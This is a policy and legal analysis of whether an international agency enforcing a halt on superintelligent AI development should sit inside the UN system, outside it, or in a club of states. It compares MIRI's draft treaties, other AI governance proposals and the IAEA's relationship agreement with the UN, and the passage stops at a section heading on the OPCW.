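# Placing an AI halt agency inside or outside the United Nations system

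## What a halt agency would do and how it could be tied to the UN

A halt agency is a proposed international body that would administer a worldwide ban on developing superintelligent AI and verify that states comply. No such agency exists as of December 2026, but several groups have drafted treaties that would create one. Drafters have to decide whether to make it a specialized agency of the United Nations, a separate treaty organization tied to the UN by agreement, or a body outside the UN whose founding states choose the members. This choice affects how quickly governments could set the agency up, whether the United States and China would join, and what could happen after inspectors found a violation.

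### Superintelligence and the halt

Superintelligence here means AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would roughly match humans at those tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same definition of superintelligence in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which argues for a halt. Their treaty text, drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with AI risk, defines it more starkly as any AI capable enough that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

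Inspectors could not apply either definition. Nobody can reliably predict, before training, what a new model will be able to do, and a test that found a finished superintelligence would come too late. So the MIRI draft sets limits on things inspectors can measure, and treats anyone who exceeds those limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence.

The main measure is the amount of computing used in training, the process that adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well. It is counted in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Under the draft, states would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further by more than 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025,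 took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the limit is below what developers had already used by then.

Inspectors can also count hardware. Any cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. This limit makes the training limit enforceable. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6×10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone hiding a cluster just under the limit could in principle finish a banned run, but very slowly.

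Limits on computing would not work for long by themselves, because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years and would fall below the threshold for monitoring. The halt would therefore also cover some research, mainly on more efficient training of general-purpose models and on better AI chips. Medical AI, self-driving cars and other narrow applications would stay legal. The halt would have no fixed end date and might last decades.

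MIRI's team wrote in 2025 that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. The mood has shifted somewhat since. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in September that Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, had called on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details. A slowdown with oversight would still fall well short of a ban.

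### The agency's jobs

A halt agency would have to keep the rules current, since a threshold that is safe one year may be useless a few years later. If every member state had to ratify each new threshold, the treaty would quickly fall behind. In the MIRI draft, the agency's head can change thresholds immediately when delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council approves it.

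The agency would also track chips. States would submit a register of their large clusters within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, update it at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until the agency certified their destruction.

The agency would routinely inspect declared data centres and also carry out challenge inspections, short-notice visits to places where someone suspects undeclared activity. The draft gives a state 24 hours to admit inspectors. Research is much harder to inspect than hardware, because a few people with ordinary computers may be able to do it. Here Scher and colleagues rely on interviews with researchers, on whistleblowers, and above all on member states' intelligence services. They think it unrealistic to give the agency its own intelligence service. That seems right, but it means the agency would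 learn many of the most important facts from governments with interests in the outcome.

Judging whether a state has broken the rules is partly technical and partly political, and under a halt it would have to be done fast. An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with a limit of ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Finally, the agency would report violations. A formal report of a state's violation to the UN Security Council is called a referral. Whether the agency is part of the UN matters most for this task. Inspectors can count chips whether or not they work for the UN, but only the Security Council can order sanctions that nearly every country has a legal duty to apply.

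### The UN bodies involved

Under the United Nations Charter, the organization's founding treaty, the General Assembly consists of all 193 member states, with one vote each. It can discuss almost anything and make recommendations, but on questions of peace and security it cannot compel a state to act. It also controls the UN's budget and divides the cost among the members. Payments that members owe in this way are called assessed contributions.

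The Security Council has fifteen members. Ten serve two-year terms, and five are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Once the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can order economic sanctions or authorize force, and UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. A substantive decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it. Both states that lead in AI are permanent members, so the Council could not order sanctions against either of them unless that state let the decision pass.

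The Economic and Social Council negotiates the agreements that bring specialized agencies into the UN system, subject to the General Assembly's approval. The Assembly elects the Council's 54 members, who decide by simple majority, and none of them has a veto.

The Secretariat is the UN's staff, led by the Secretary-General. Its officials must not take instructions from any government. The Secretary-General can also alert the Security Council to a threat to peace without waiting for a state to do so.

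### Three placements, and a fourth

A specialized agency is an organization with its own treaty, members and budget that has joined the UN system through an agreement with the Economic and Social Council, under Articles 57 and 63 of the Charter. The World Health Organization (WHO), for example, has its own constitution and governing bodies and gets its money from assessed and voluntary contributions. The General Assembly does not run it. UNGM's *The UN System Organizations*, a directory on the UN's procurement portal, lists fifteen specialized agencies, which work in fields including health, aviation, post, labour and finance, and none of which polices a weapon.

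The bodies that police weapons appear in that directory under another heading, "related organizations". The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to bombs. It is an autonomous treaty organization, with its own treaty and governing organs, and is not a specialized agency. It is tied to the UN by a relationship agreement, a treaty between the two organizations that sets out how they report to each other and cooperate. The agreement, in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations* (1959), places the agency "under the aegis of the United Nations" and in the next paragraph recognizes it as autonomous. The practical difference is that specialized agencies such as the WHO report to the Economic and Social Council, whereas the IAEA reports to the General Assembly every year and takes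 cases of non-compliance to the Assembly and the Security Council.

The labels are imprecise. The UN's overview of its system describes the specialized agencies as autonomous too, and UNGM lists the World Trade Organization among the related organizations while noting that it is not part of the UN system. This report uses "UN system" to mean the UN's own organs and programmes, the specialized agencies, and the related organizations linked to the UN by agreement, so the WHO and the IAEA are both inside it.

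A club body is outside the UN system. Its founding states set it up among themselves and decide who else may join. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the world's rules against money laundering, began this way in July 1989, when the G7 group of rich democracies created it. According to *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* (2015), a legal commentary from Oxford University Press, its mandate is not binding, and lawyers can ask whether it even resembles an international organization. Even so, under FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), members admit newcomers by consensus, review one another's laws, identify uncooperative countries outside the group, and coordinate action against the threat those countries pose. A club can therefore put pressure on states that never joined it. It can also support the UN's work from outside, as FATF does by helping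 countries apply the financial side of Security Council resolutions.

The fourth possibility is a subsidiary organ, which the General Assembly or the Security Council can create inside the UN by resolution, without a new treaty. The Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue among governments this way in August 2025, but neither has the power to stop a training run.

### Where the IAEA comparison comes from

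Most proposals for a halt agency model it partly on the IAEA. The comparison entered wide public debate on 22 May 2023 with OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, with authority to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for projects above some threshold of capability or computing. UN Secretary-General António Guterres expressed support for an IAEA-like body for AI the same year, as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) records.

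Scholars had proposed the idea before the OpenAI post made it famous. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review covering 49 proposals for new AI bodies, counts Nindler's plan for an enforcement agency, modelled on the IAEA and the body that monitors nuclear tests, among the relatively early ones.

The post, however, proposed an agency to supervise the building of superintelligence, not to halt it. It argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Proposals for a halt keep the idea of inspectors but change the rule they enforce, so support for "an IAEA for AI" does not count as support for a halt.

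Comparison with existing bodies also leaves open where to place the agency. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) sketched an organization that would set safety standards for advanced AI and possibly monitor compliance. They named three parallels, which are the International Civil Aviation Organization (a UN specialized agency), the IAEA (an autonomous treaty organization) and FATF (an intergovernmental club). They did not try to settle whether the new body should be created from scratch or grow out of an existing one.

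### Six tests

The later sections compare the placements by how quickly the agency could be created, whether the United States and China would take part, how much power the agency would have to act on violations, whether it would cover all relevant states, how independent it would be, and whether it would survive if a major member left.

Speed matters because the job gets harder as algorithms improve and chips spread to more places. Participation and reach are separate tests because a halt can fail at either. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They estimated that if the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, the pause would last until the next contender arrived, likely a couple of years later. These are rough guesses from one moment in a fast-moving field. If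 they are approximately right, a pact between the two countries would gain some time but could not sustain a halt of decades.

Power to act covers everything that follows once the agency finds a violation, from trade restrictions by a few members to binding sanctions by the Security Council. Independence means that the agency can reach and publish a finding that its strongest members dislike. This can conflict with participation. Under the MIRI draft, the agency must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. That probably makes both more willing to join, but it makes the agency less independent of them.

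A halt lasting decades would have to survive many changes of government, and American doubts about the UN are already a problem. Tony Oweke, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who helped secure the creation of the UN's two new AI bodies, told Stokel-Walker that any UN role beyond convening discussions would depend on persuading the US government and its allies to invest in the UN. Oweke called persuading them "an extremely uphill task".

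The test of whether both the United States and China would join should carry the most weight. If either refused, the agency would be administering a ban that one of the two leading developers had not accepted, and no strength on the other five tests would make up for that. By contrast, states can speed up a slow ratification by applying the treaty provisionally, and they can add other missing members later.

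## What draft treaties and agency proposals choose

The most detailed plan for a halt agency puts it outside the UN system, under the joint control of the United States and China. Plans to regulate AI without halting it vary much more, from a network of national institutes to a small office in the UN Secretariat. Researchers, campaigners and appointed experts wrote nearly all of these plans, and no state has signed any of the draft treaties. The drafts are therefore better evidence of what informed people think would work than of what governments would accept. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, one of two halt treaties from MIRI, opens with its writers' admission that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

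### A council of two

Scher and colleagues call the states in their agreement a coalition and give it two organs. The Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, sets policy, adopts the budget, approves challenge inspections and appoints the agency's head. The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work of a halt agency and proposes changes to the technical rules.

The council can act only with the consent of every member. Each member can also veto any decision of the Technical Body. The council may invite other states of its choosing to its debates and show them sensitive material.

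The Director-General heads the Technical Body for four years and can serve a second term, but the council can end the appointment early. In an emergency, the Director-General can change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research for thirty days. A change lasts longer only if every council member approves it. Only council members pay for the regular budget, on a scale they agree among themselves.

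Scher and colleagues defend this design mainly by arguing that no agreement could work without the two countries that lead in AI, and that the voting rules should reflect this. They add that a rule can change faster when it needs the consent of two governments rather than many. They expect nearly all other states to follow in order to gain access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses or, if necessary, because of sanctions. They leave the council's later membership to negotiation, although MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account published after the agreement, describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" American and Chinese.

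The argument about speed holds only while the two governments agree. When they don't, the old rule stays, and an old rule gets weaker as training methods improve. Suppose a new method gets the same results from a tenth of the computing, and the Director-General responds by cutting the threshold for monitoring from 10²² FLOP to 10²¹. If either government objects, the old threshold comes back after thirty days, and runs just below 10²² go unmonitored again. Larger runs are less of a problem, because American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each one in writing and the stricter government can simply refuse. The consensus rule also makes it hard to relax the limits, which Scher and colleagues count in its favour. But a government that wanted looser limits would often only have to wait. (The ban on research into better training methods is supposed to prevent this. It would have to work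 very well.)

Inspections are a bigger problem. A challenge inspection needs the consent of every council member, so the United States could block one in Texas and China could block one in Inner Mongolia. The council also decides whether a state has broken the agreement, presumably also by consensus. It could therefore act against any country except the United States and China, the two most able to build superintelligence.

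The agreement addresses this by relying more on the two governments than on the council. Each would run its own verification, with full access to the Technical Body's information, and could act alone if it had credible evidence of cheating. Scher and colleagues cite the American–Soviet missile treaties, which left each side to check on the other. Between the United States and China, the agency would mostly be a shared source of facts, and the threat of retaliation would enforce the agreement.

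Other countries would have much less say. A company in France or India that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP would need American and Chinese inspectors on site and written approval from both. Amendments take effect as soon as the council agrees on them. The other parties may send in suggestions, which the council can ignore. (Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would adhere through a side arrangement.)

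Scher and colleagues accept that the other permanent members of the Security Council, and other strong states, will join only if it suits their interests. They are confident that nearly every state would join because of American and Chinese influence. That influence is real, but they have no test of whether it would be enough. A strong state might well hold out for a seat on the coalition's council. Every new seat adds a veto, so the more seats the coalition grants to widen its membership, the weaker the argument about speed becomes.

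### Fifteen seats and no veto

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has nearly the same technical rules but a very different governing structure. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency, with a conference in which every party has one vote. The conference would set policy, oversee the budget and elect ten of the fifteen members of an Executive Council for two-year terms. The other five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

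This arrangement copies the make-up of the Security Council but leaves out the veto. Most decisions, including those on challenge inspections, need a simple majority, while appointing or recalling the Director-General takes two-thirds. If all fifteen members voted, eight could order an inspection in the United States or China against that country's wishes. The inspected state would still have to approve the inspectors, as under the coalition agreement, so it could stall. A majority could also keep an emergency rule change in force beyond its thirty days, after trying for a day to reach consensus.

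Funding and information sharing would also differ. All parties would fund the agency, on a scale derived from the UN's. The agency would keep what it learned about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation, in which case it would inform every party. Under the coalition agreement, all information goes to Washington and Beijing.

On paper this agency is more independent and better able to tighten its rules. But the two leading states seem less likely to accept it, since each could be outvoted on whether foreign inspectors may enter its most sensitive data centres. The treaty itself is also harder to amend, because a single party's objection can block a change, whereas the coalition needs only its council's consent.

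### What the halt treaties leave to the UN

Neither draft puts its agency in the UN system or provides for a relationship agreement. Both send disputes to the Executive Council. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues point out that the executive council under the Chemical Weapons Convention takes serious cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council. They add that their own council's recommendations could also go to those bodies, though the treaty text does not require this.

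The UN's main part in enforcement comes just before the use of force. Both drafts allow Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. A state should normally try other measures first, including trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The state would make this appeal itself, which is weaker than a referral by the agency backed by its inspectors' findings. In an emergency, the state could skip the appeal.

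Both drafts base the use of force on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which they extend to pre-emptive action. The parties promise not to treat such action as aggression. Countries outside the treaty have made no such promise, and they are the main target of the coalition's efforts to stop AI hardware from spreading. Against them, a binding Security Council decision would add authority that the treaty cannot supply. If the United States and China both wanted that decision, only Britain, France or Russia could veto it. If the United States or China were the culprit, an appeal to the Council would almost certainly fail, whether the agency was inside or outside the UN.

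A smaller gap is that neither draft names a depositary, the government or official that keeps the original treaty and records which states have joined. A state that wants to leave notifies the agency. Drafters could name the UN Secretary-General, who is the depositary for many treaties, without giving the UN any say over the agency.

### Between regulation and a halt

Several other proposals would forbid some AI development without stopping all frontier work. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed those published since 2023. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a UN treaty to prohibit dangerous AI. It would create an organization for monitoring, enforcement and research, and the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the treaty's limit on training. A UN treaty need not create a UN agency. The IAEA is autonomous, although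 a UN conference approved its statute in 1956.

Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would set up a commission and ban all training above 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP. Only a joint international laboratory could train models using between 10²³ FLOP and that ceiling. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti and Bilge wrote with two co-authors, also favors limiting training computation rather than model size. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants an international AI safety agency and prioritizes participation by the United States and China, then the EU.

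Scholefield and colleagues then propose their own treaty, which would regulate AI development and allow it to be paused. National AI safety institutes would set a computing threshold and test the models above it. If they judged a model too dangerous, the states in the treaty would have to ensure that its development paused. The United States and China would have to be parties, and no developer would be exempt, including a joint international laboratory.

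The proposal builds on existing institutes because the British and American ones had already jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It suggests an international body for inspections, to reduce suspicion between states, but describes no organization above the institutes and no tie to the UN. Governments would enforce the treaty at home. That could be good enough for routine safety testing, but it is a weak foundation for a halt, because each government would mainly want assurance about its rivals, and those rivals would be policing themselves.

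Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, take a slower legal route to a stronger set of institutions. States would first sign a broad treaty on aims and principles, then negotiate protocols with specific duties. This lets them agree quickly on generalities and leave the arguments for later, although the hard part of a halt is in the specifics. The first protocol would sort AI into four levels of risk:

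- States could regulate the least risky systems as they liked.
- Systems with manageable risks would need a licence under common global standards.
- Only an international joint laboratory could develop and run the next level.
- Nobody could develop systems of unacceptable risk until adequate safety and control methods existed.

The protocol's political council would set the risk levels and could apply sanctions. A superintelligence that nobody knew how to control would presumably belong at the top level, so the protocol could become a halt without a new treaty if the council judged the risk high enough. A scientific commission, a standards and monitoring agency, the laboratory and an adjudicator would work alongside the council. Cass-Beggs and colleagues leave open whether these bodies would be new or grow out of existing ones, and they give the Security Council no role.

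They would begin with a core group of states because the problem is urgent, which is a good reason, and extend the protocol to every country later. But they also want a legitimate, globally representative process to make all decisions about risks to humanity as a whole, and in the protocol's first years the core group would make those decisions for everyone else.

### Proposals that start from the UN

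*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) is a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose members served in a personal capacity. It recommends a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, programmes to spread AI's benefits, and an AI office in the Secretariat to connect them. It does not propose an international AI agency, and discusses one only in its reflections on institutional models, under a heading phrased as a question.

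Much of this restraint comes from the problem they saw. There were already hundreds of AI guides, frameworks and sets of principles, but they worried that these initiatives left out most countries and did not fit together. They also worried that many UN bodies dealt with AI while none covered the whole subject. A "light, agile structure" close to the Secretary-General is a sensible remedy for poor coordination, but it would not stop a state from training a forbidden model.

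The Advisory Body bases its case for a global approach partly on participation in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, while 118 took part in none. The 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and none of the 29 in its Western group. The sample included texts from the G7 and the G20, which deliberately limit their membership, so a large gap was to be expected, but the count does show that most countries had no say in these initiatives. Their absence might not undermine a halt at first, since frontier training is concentrated in very few places, but it would matter more as chips spread, or if developers moved to countries outside the treaty.

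In May 2025, a second group of experts went further in a report to the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) summarizes the report. The panel, which included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Xue Lan from China, called for a special Assembly session on AGI, a global observatory, a system to certify AGI as safe, and consideration of a UN convention and an international agency. These measures would regulate AGI rather than halt it, since the panel wanted safe AGI and a fair distribution of its benefits. The panel did not settle the agency's legal form.

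The Council of Presidents consists of former presidents of the Assembly (dw2, 2025, *Governance of the transition to AGI*), and they do not speak for the member states. Presenting the report as a warning from the United Nations, as NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* did, can therefore mislead readers. The panel's chair, Jerome Glenn, was still presenting the subject to the Council a year later, in the slides for *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026).

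The most recent exchange began on 2 July 2026, when Sam Altman of OpenAI called in the *Financial Times* for a "simple framework" to govern advanced AI. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, replied four days later in Singapore's *Straits Times* with *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026). They describe his proposal as a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others. Such a forum would be much looser than the IAEA-like inspectorate that Altman co-signed a call for in 2023. They objected that he had left out the UN entirely, in the same week that its new dialogue on AI governance was to hold its first session in Geneva.

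Both had been involved in the UN Advisory Body, which did not recommend an agency in 2024, but they now want one. They argue that AI has since advanced faster, geopolitics has hardened, and the social effects are easier to see. Their proposed International Artificial Intelligence Agency would maintain shared evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reports, help governments build expertise, and give them a trusted place to exchange information about the most serious risks. It would not license every model, and they give it no power to stop a model.

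Chesterman and Hall's method is closer to Altman's than their criticism of him suggests. They think waiting for unanimity would lead to paralysis, so their agency could begin as a coalition of committed states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies. Britain, France, India, Japan, Singapore and other middle powers would build momentum. The United States and China would be indispensable in the long run, but should not be able to delay the agency's start. This is plausible for an agency that collects evidence and writes standards, since it can do useful work without some members. But a halt agency could not start this way, because it needs both the United States and China from the beginning.

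China's position also complicates the case for bypassing the UN. Cass-Beggs and colleagues noted in 2024 that China had expressed support for a UN-led process to establish an institution for governing AI. If China still prefers this, the proposal for a two-country council rests partly on a guess about what China would give up in return for a veto.

Only the two MIRI drafts give the Security Council a role in enforcement, and both make that role optional. No proposal explicitly asks for a UN specialized agency, although the agency that the expert panel wants the UN to consider could become one.

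| Proposal | Aim | Placement | Members at the start | Who decides | Link to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Halt | Outside the UN | United States and China on the council; other states can join the treaty | Council, by consensus | States may appeal to it before using force |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Halt | Outside the UN | All parties, with a 15-seat council | Council, mostly by majority | Same optional appeal; its permanent members get five seats |
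| Scholefield and colleagues | Regulation with a power to pause | Network of national institutes | Must include the United States and China | Institutes judge risk; states enforce | None |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Regulation, with a ban on the riskiest systems | New or adapted bodies | A core group of states | Political council | None |
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI | Regulation | Office in the UN Secretariat | All UN members | Governments; the office coordinates | None |
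| Expert panel, in The Millennium Project | Regulation | Possible UN convention and agency | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Altman, as described by Chesterman and Hall | Regulation | US-led forum | Governments, technical experts and others | Left open, under US leadership | None |
| Chesterman and Hall | Regulation | Independent agency with a UN role | Coalition of willing states and institutions | Left open | None |

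## What the UN Charter and relationship agreements provide

Neither of MIRI's halt treaties provides for a relationship agreement with the UN, so a drafter who wanted one would have to start from existing texts. The UN Charter sets some of the terms for a specialized agency. An inspectorate without that status could be modeled on the IAEA's 1957 agreement or the later agreement of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the worldwide ban on chemical weapons. The legal differences between the possible placements are smaller than their names suggest.

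### How an organization becomes a specialized agency

States first found a specialized agency by treaty, and the UN then brings it into relationship with itself. Article 57 of the United Nations Charter covers organizations with wide international responsibilities in "economic, social, cultural, educational, health, and related fields". Article 59 provides for the UN to start negotiations among the states concerned when its economic and social aims require a new agency, so a halt agency could begin with talks convened by the UN.

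Peace and security are not on Article 57's list. A halt agency would search data centres for a technology that its members considered a danger to everyone, which looks more like arms control than economic cooperation. But training AI models is an industrial activity, and the list's phrase "related fields" is vague. Changing the list would mean amending the Charter, which requires ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so any argument would be about the existing wording. Opponents could use that wording to delay the agency, but they probably could not stop a majority that wanted it.

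The agreement under Article 63 needs a simple majority in both the Economic and Social Council and the General Assembly, or two-thirds in the Assembly if it treats the matter as an important question. No state can veto the agreement at the UN. The agency's own treaty would determine how the agency approves it. With a two-country executive council like the one Scher and colleagues propose, either the United States or China could refuse the agreement.

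The Economic and Social Council may consult a specialized agency, make recommendations and arrange to receive regular reports, but the Charter gives the Council no power to issue orders.

The Assembly controls the UN's own budget, but it has less power over the budget of a specialized agency. Under Article 17(3), it approves any financial arrangements between the UN and the agency, and it examines the agency's administrative budget to make recommendations. It could recommend that a halt agency with this status spend less on offices, but it could not cut the number of inspectors. Secrecy might be a bigger concern, because even an administrative budget can reveal how many inspectors an agency has.

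### Charter duties that reach a club body

A club body would have no agreement with the UN, but nearly all of its members would be UN members and still bound by the Charter. Under Article 103, their Charter duties prevail over their duties under any other treaty. If the halt treaty entitled every compliant state to buy AI chips for permitted uses, and the Security Council ordered an embargo on chip sales to one of those states, the others would have to apply the embargo despite the treaty. Article 48 also requires UN members to carry out the Council's decisions both directly and through the international agencies they belong to.

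The same rule is awkward for the pre-emptive Protective Actions that both MIRI drafts allow. UN members have promised not to use force against other states, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The parties cannot, by an agreement among themselves, take away the protection that the Charter gives to a country outside the treaty. (Article 53 also forbids regional bodies to take enforcement action without the Security Council's authorization. A worldwide club is not obviously regional, but a state that it attacked would surely raise the point.)

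Under Article 35, any UN member can bring a dangerous situation to the Security Council or the General Assembly, so one member of a club could present the club's findings even though the club itself would have no standing to do so. That member could not rely on the club's treaty before any UN body, however, unless the treaty had been registered with the UN Secretariat, as Article 102 requires. Registration also means publication, which could be a problem for a halt treaty with secret annexes.

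### The IAEA agreement, clause by clause

The IAEA agreement has 24 articles, about half of them on housekeeping such as statistics, publicity and pensions.

Article I of the IAEA's relationship agreement with the UN places the IAEA under the UN's aegis only "as specified in this Agreement", which limits the UN's authority to what the later clauses provide. In return for the UN recognizing its autonomy, the IAEA promises to act in line with UN policies that further safeguarded worldwide disarmament. A halt agency that copied this promise, with AI in place of disarmament, would commit itself to policies that the UN has mostly not yet written.

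Article II of the IAEA's relationship agreement with the UN allows either organization to withhold information if it judges that disclosure would breach the confidence of a member or of anyone else who supplied the information. But Article II is subject to Article IX, which requires the IAEA to give the Security Council, on request, whatever information and assistance the Council requires to maintain or restore peace. On a plain reading, the IAEA may withhold confidential information from the General Assembly but not from the Security Council.

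The agency must report annually to the General Assembly, "when appropriate" to the Security Council, and to the Economic and Social Council on matters within that body's field. Under Article III, it must also notify the Security Council whenever its work raises a question within the Council's competence. This duty is broader than the duty to refer violations, since a question of peace can arise before anyone has proved a breach. The article sets no deadline for a notice and does not specify which part of the agency must send it.

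An annual report gives governments a regular chance to ask questions, but a treaty cannot make them ask any. At its sixty-first session, for example, the General Assembly took note of the IAEA's report for 2005 and asked the Secretary-General to send the agency the records of the discussion, according to the United Nations' *Report of the International Atomic Energy Agency*.

The UN's influence over the agency is also mild. Article V requires the agency to consider any resolution about it from the Assembly or one of the UN's councils and, if asked, to report what it did in response, but does not require it to comply.

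The UN has slightly more power over the IAEA's agenda than the IAEA has over the UN's. If the UN proposes an item for discussion, the IAEA's head must put it on a provisional agenda, but if the IAEA proposes one, the Secretary-General only has to bring it to the attention of the appropriate UN body. The Secretary-General may attend the IAEA's main meetings without a vote, and the IAEA's head may address the Security Council if invited.

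Under Article X, the UN promises to take the steps needed for the agency to seek advisory opinions from the International Court of Justice on legal questions arising from the agency's work. This excludes questions about its relationship with the UN or the specialized agencies. A halt agency might ask whether its treaty covers a training method that nobody had thought of when states signed it. It could not sue a state that cheated, because only states can be parties to cases before the Court.

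Article XVI of the IAEA's relationship agreement with the UN, the budget clause, is similar to Article 17(3) of the Charter. The IAEA sends its annual budget to the UN, and the General Assembly may make recommendations on its administrative part. Article XVIII commits both organizations to develop common staff standards "to the extent feasible", exchange personnel and cooperate on a common pension fund. A halt agency would need that qualification, or a stronger one, because it would compete with AI companies for chip engineers and machine-learning researchers.

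### Why the IAEA did not become a specialized agency

The United States initially wanted the IAEA to be a specialized agency. In March 1956 the US delegation proposed ten principles for the IAEA's agreement with the UN, in a paper that the United Nations (1956) issued to its Advisory Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy. The first principle recognized the IAEA as both "the specialized agency" for its work and an autonomous organization. The delegation based its plan on Articles 57 and 63 of the UN Charter and on existing agreements with specialized agencies, but conceded that this case had some unusual features.

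Several governments had already asked for a stronger UN role. In the Assembly's debate of October 1955, which the United Nations summarized in its annual report, India and five other countries proposed that the Assembly approve the agency's constitution. They also wanted the agency to send it annual reports and consider its resolutions. The Soviet Union called for an agency within the framework of the UN. The countries sponsoring the agency, with others, proposed that the Secretary-General study the question, and the study appeared the following April. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), in *Atoms for Peace*, quote a report by the American negotiator Morehead Patterson that listed the tie to the UN among the few main points of difference. The others were the make-up of the agency's board and the control and sharing of its costs. (Both men had advised the American negotiators.)

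The Advisory Committee discussed the IAEA's status at a closed meeting on 29 May 1957, chaired by Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Thirtieth Meeting (Closed)* (1957), India's delegate recalled that the Assembly had decided, after a long discussion, to avoid the term "specialized agency", and added that the IAEA's own Statute made clear that it was not one. The Soviet delegate said that the IAEA stood much closer to the UN than the specialized agencies did, and that the drafters had chosen the phrase about the UN's aegis to show this. Canada's delegate thought the phrase implied the UN's overall authority.

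So at least some of the governments involved saw the IAEA's status as a closer tie to the UN, the opposite of what "autonomous" suggests today. The delegates' statements are good evidence of their own views but weaker evidence of why the Assembly acted as it did, because India's delegate did not give the Assembly's reasons and the Soviet delegate was arguing that the IAEA should have at least the same rights as a specialized agency.

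The label also mattered less than the dispute over it suggests. Most of the American principles survive in the final agreement, including autonomy, reports to the Assembly and the Security Council, consideration of UN resolutions, and help for the Security Council. The Americans had thought all of these compatible with specialized status. If major governments disagreed over whether to call a halt agency a "specialized agency", negotiators could give way on the term and still keep nearly every clause they wanted.

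Access to the World Court was the main legal complication. Article 96 of the Charter lets the Assembly authorize "other organs of the United Nations and specialized agencies" to request advisory opinions. The UN's Legal Counsel doubted that this power covered an agency that was neither. The United States suggested that the IAEA submit its own questions once it had the Assembly's authorization, and Hammarskjöld welcomed the idea. The final text commits the UN to "take the necessary action" without settling whether Article 96 covers such an agency. Bechhoefer and Stein thought the question of whether the IAEA counted as a specialized agency for this purpose was of "somewhat academic interest."

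The committee spent more of that meeting on the word "primarily". The states preparing the new agency wanted the UN to recognize it as "primarily" responsible for the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Ralph Bunche, a senior UN official, objected that teaching about atomic energy in schools would be UNESCO's concern, and a colleague reported that the International Labour Organization was worried about losing control of workers' safety. Most of the committee wanted to keep the word, but Hammarskjöld reserved his position. The draft sent to the Assembly in July left the word out (United Nations, 1957). In exchange, the two sides recorded their understanding that the IAEA would have "the leading position in this field".

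A halt agency should expect the same quarrel, since many UN bodies already deal with AI. It could avoid much of the quarrel by claiming responsibility only for verifying limits on training and chips, rather than for AI in general, because that narrower role would have little overlap with other bodies' work.

### The OPCW agreement and the alternatives compared

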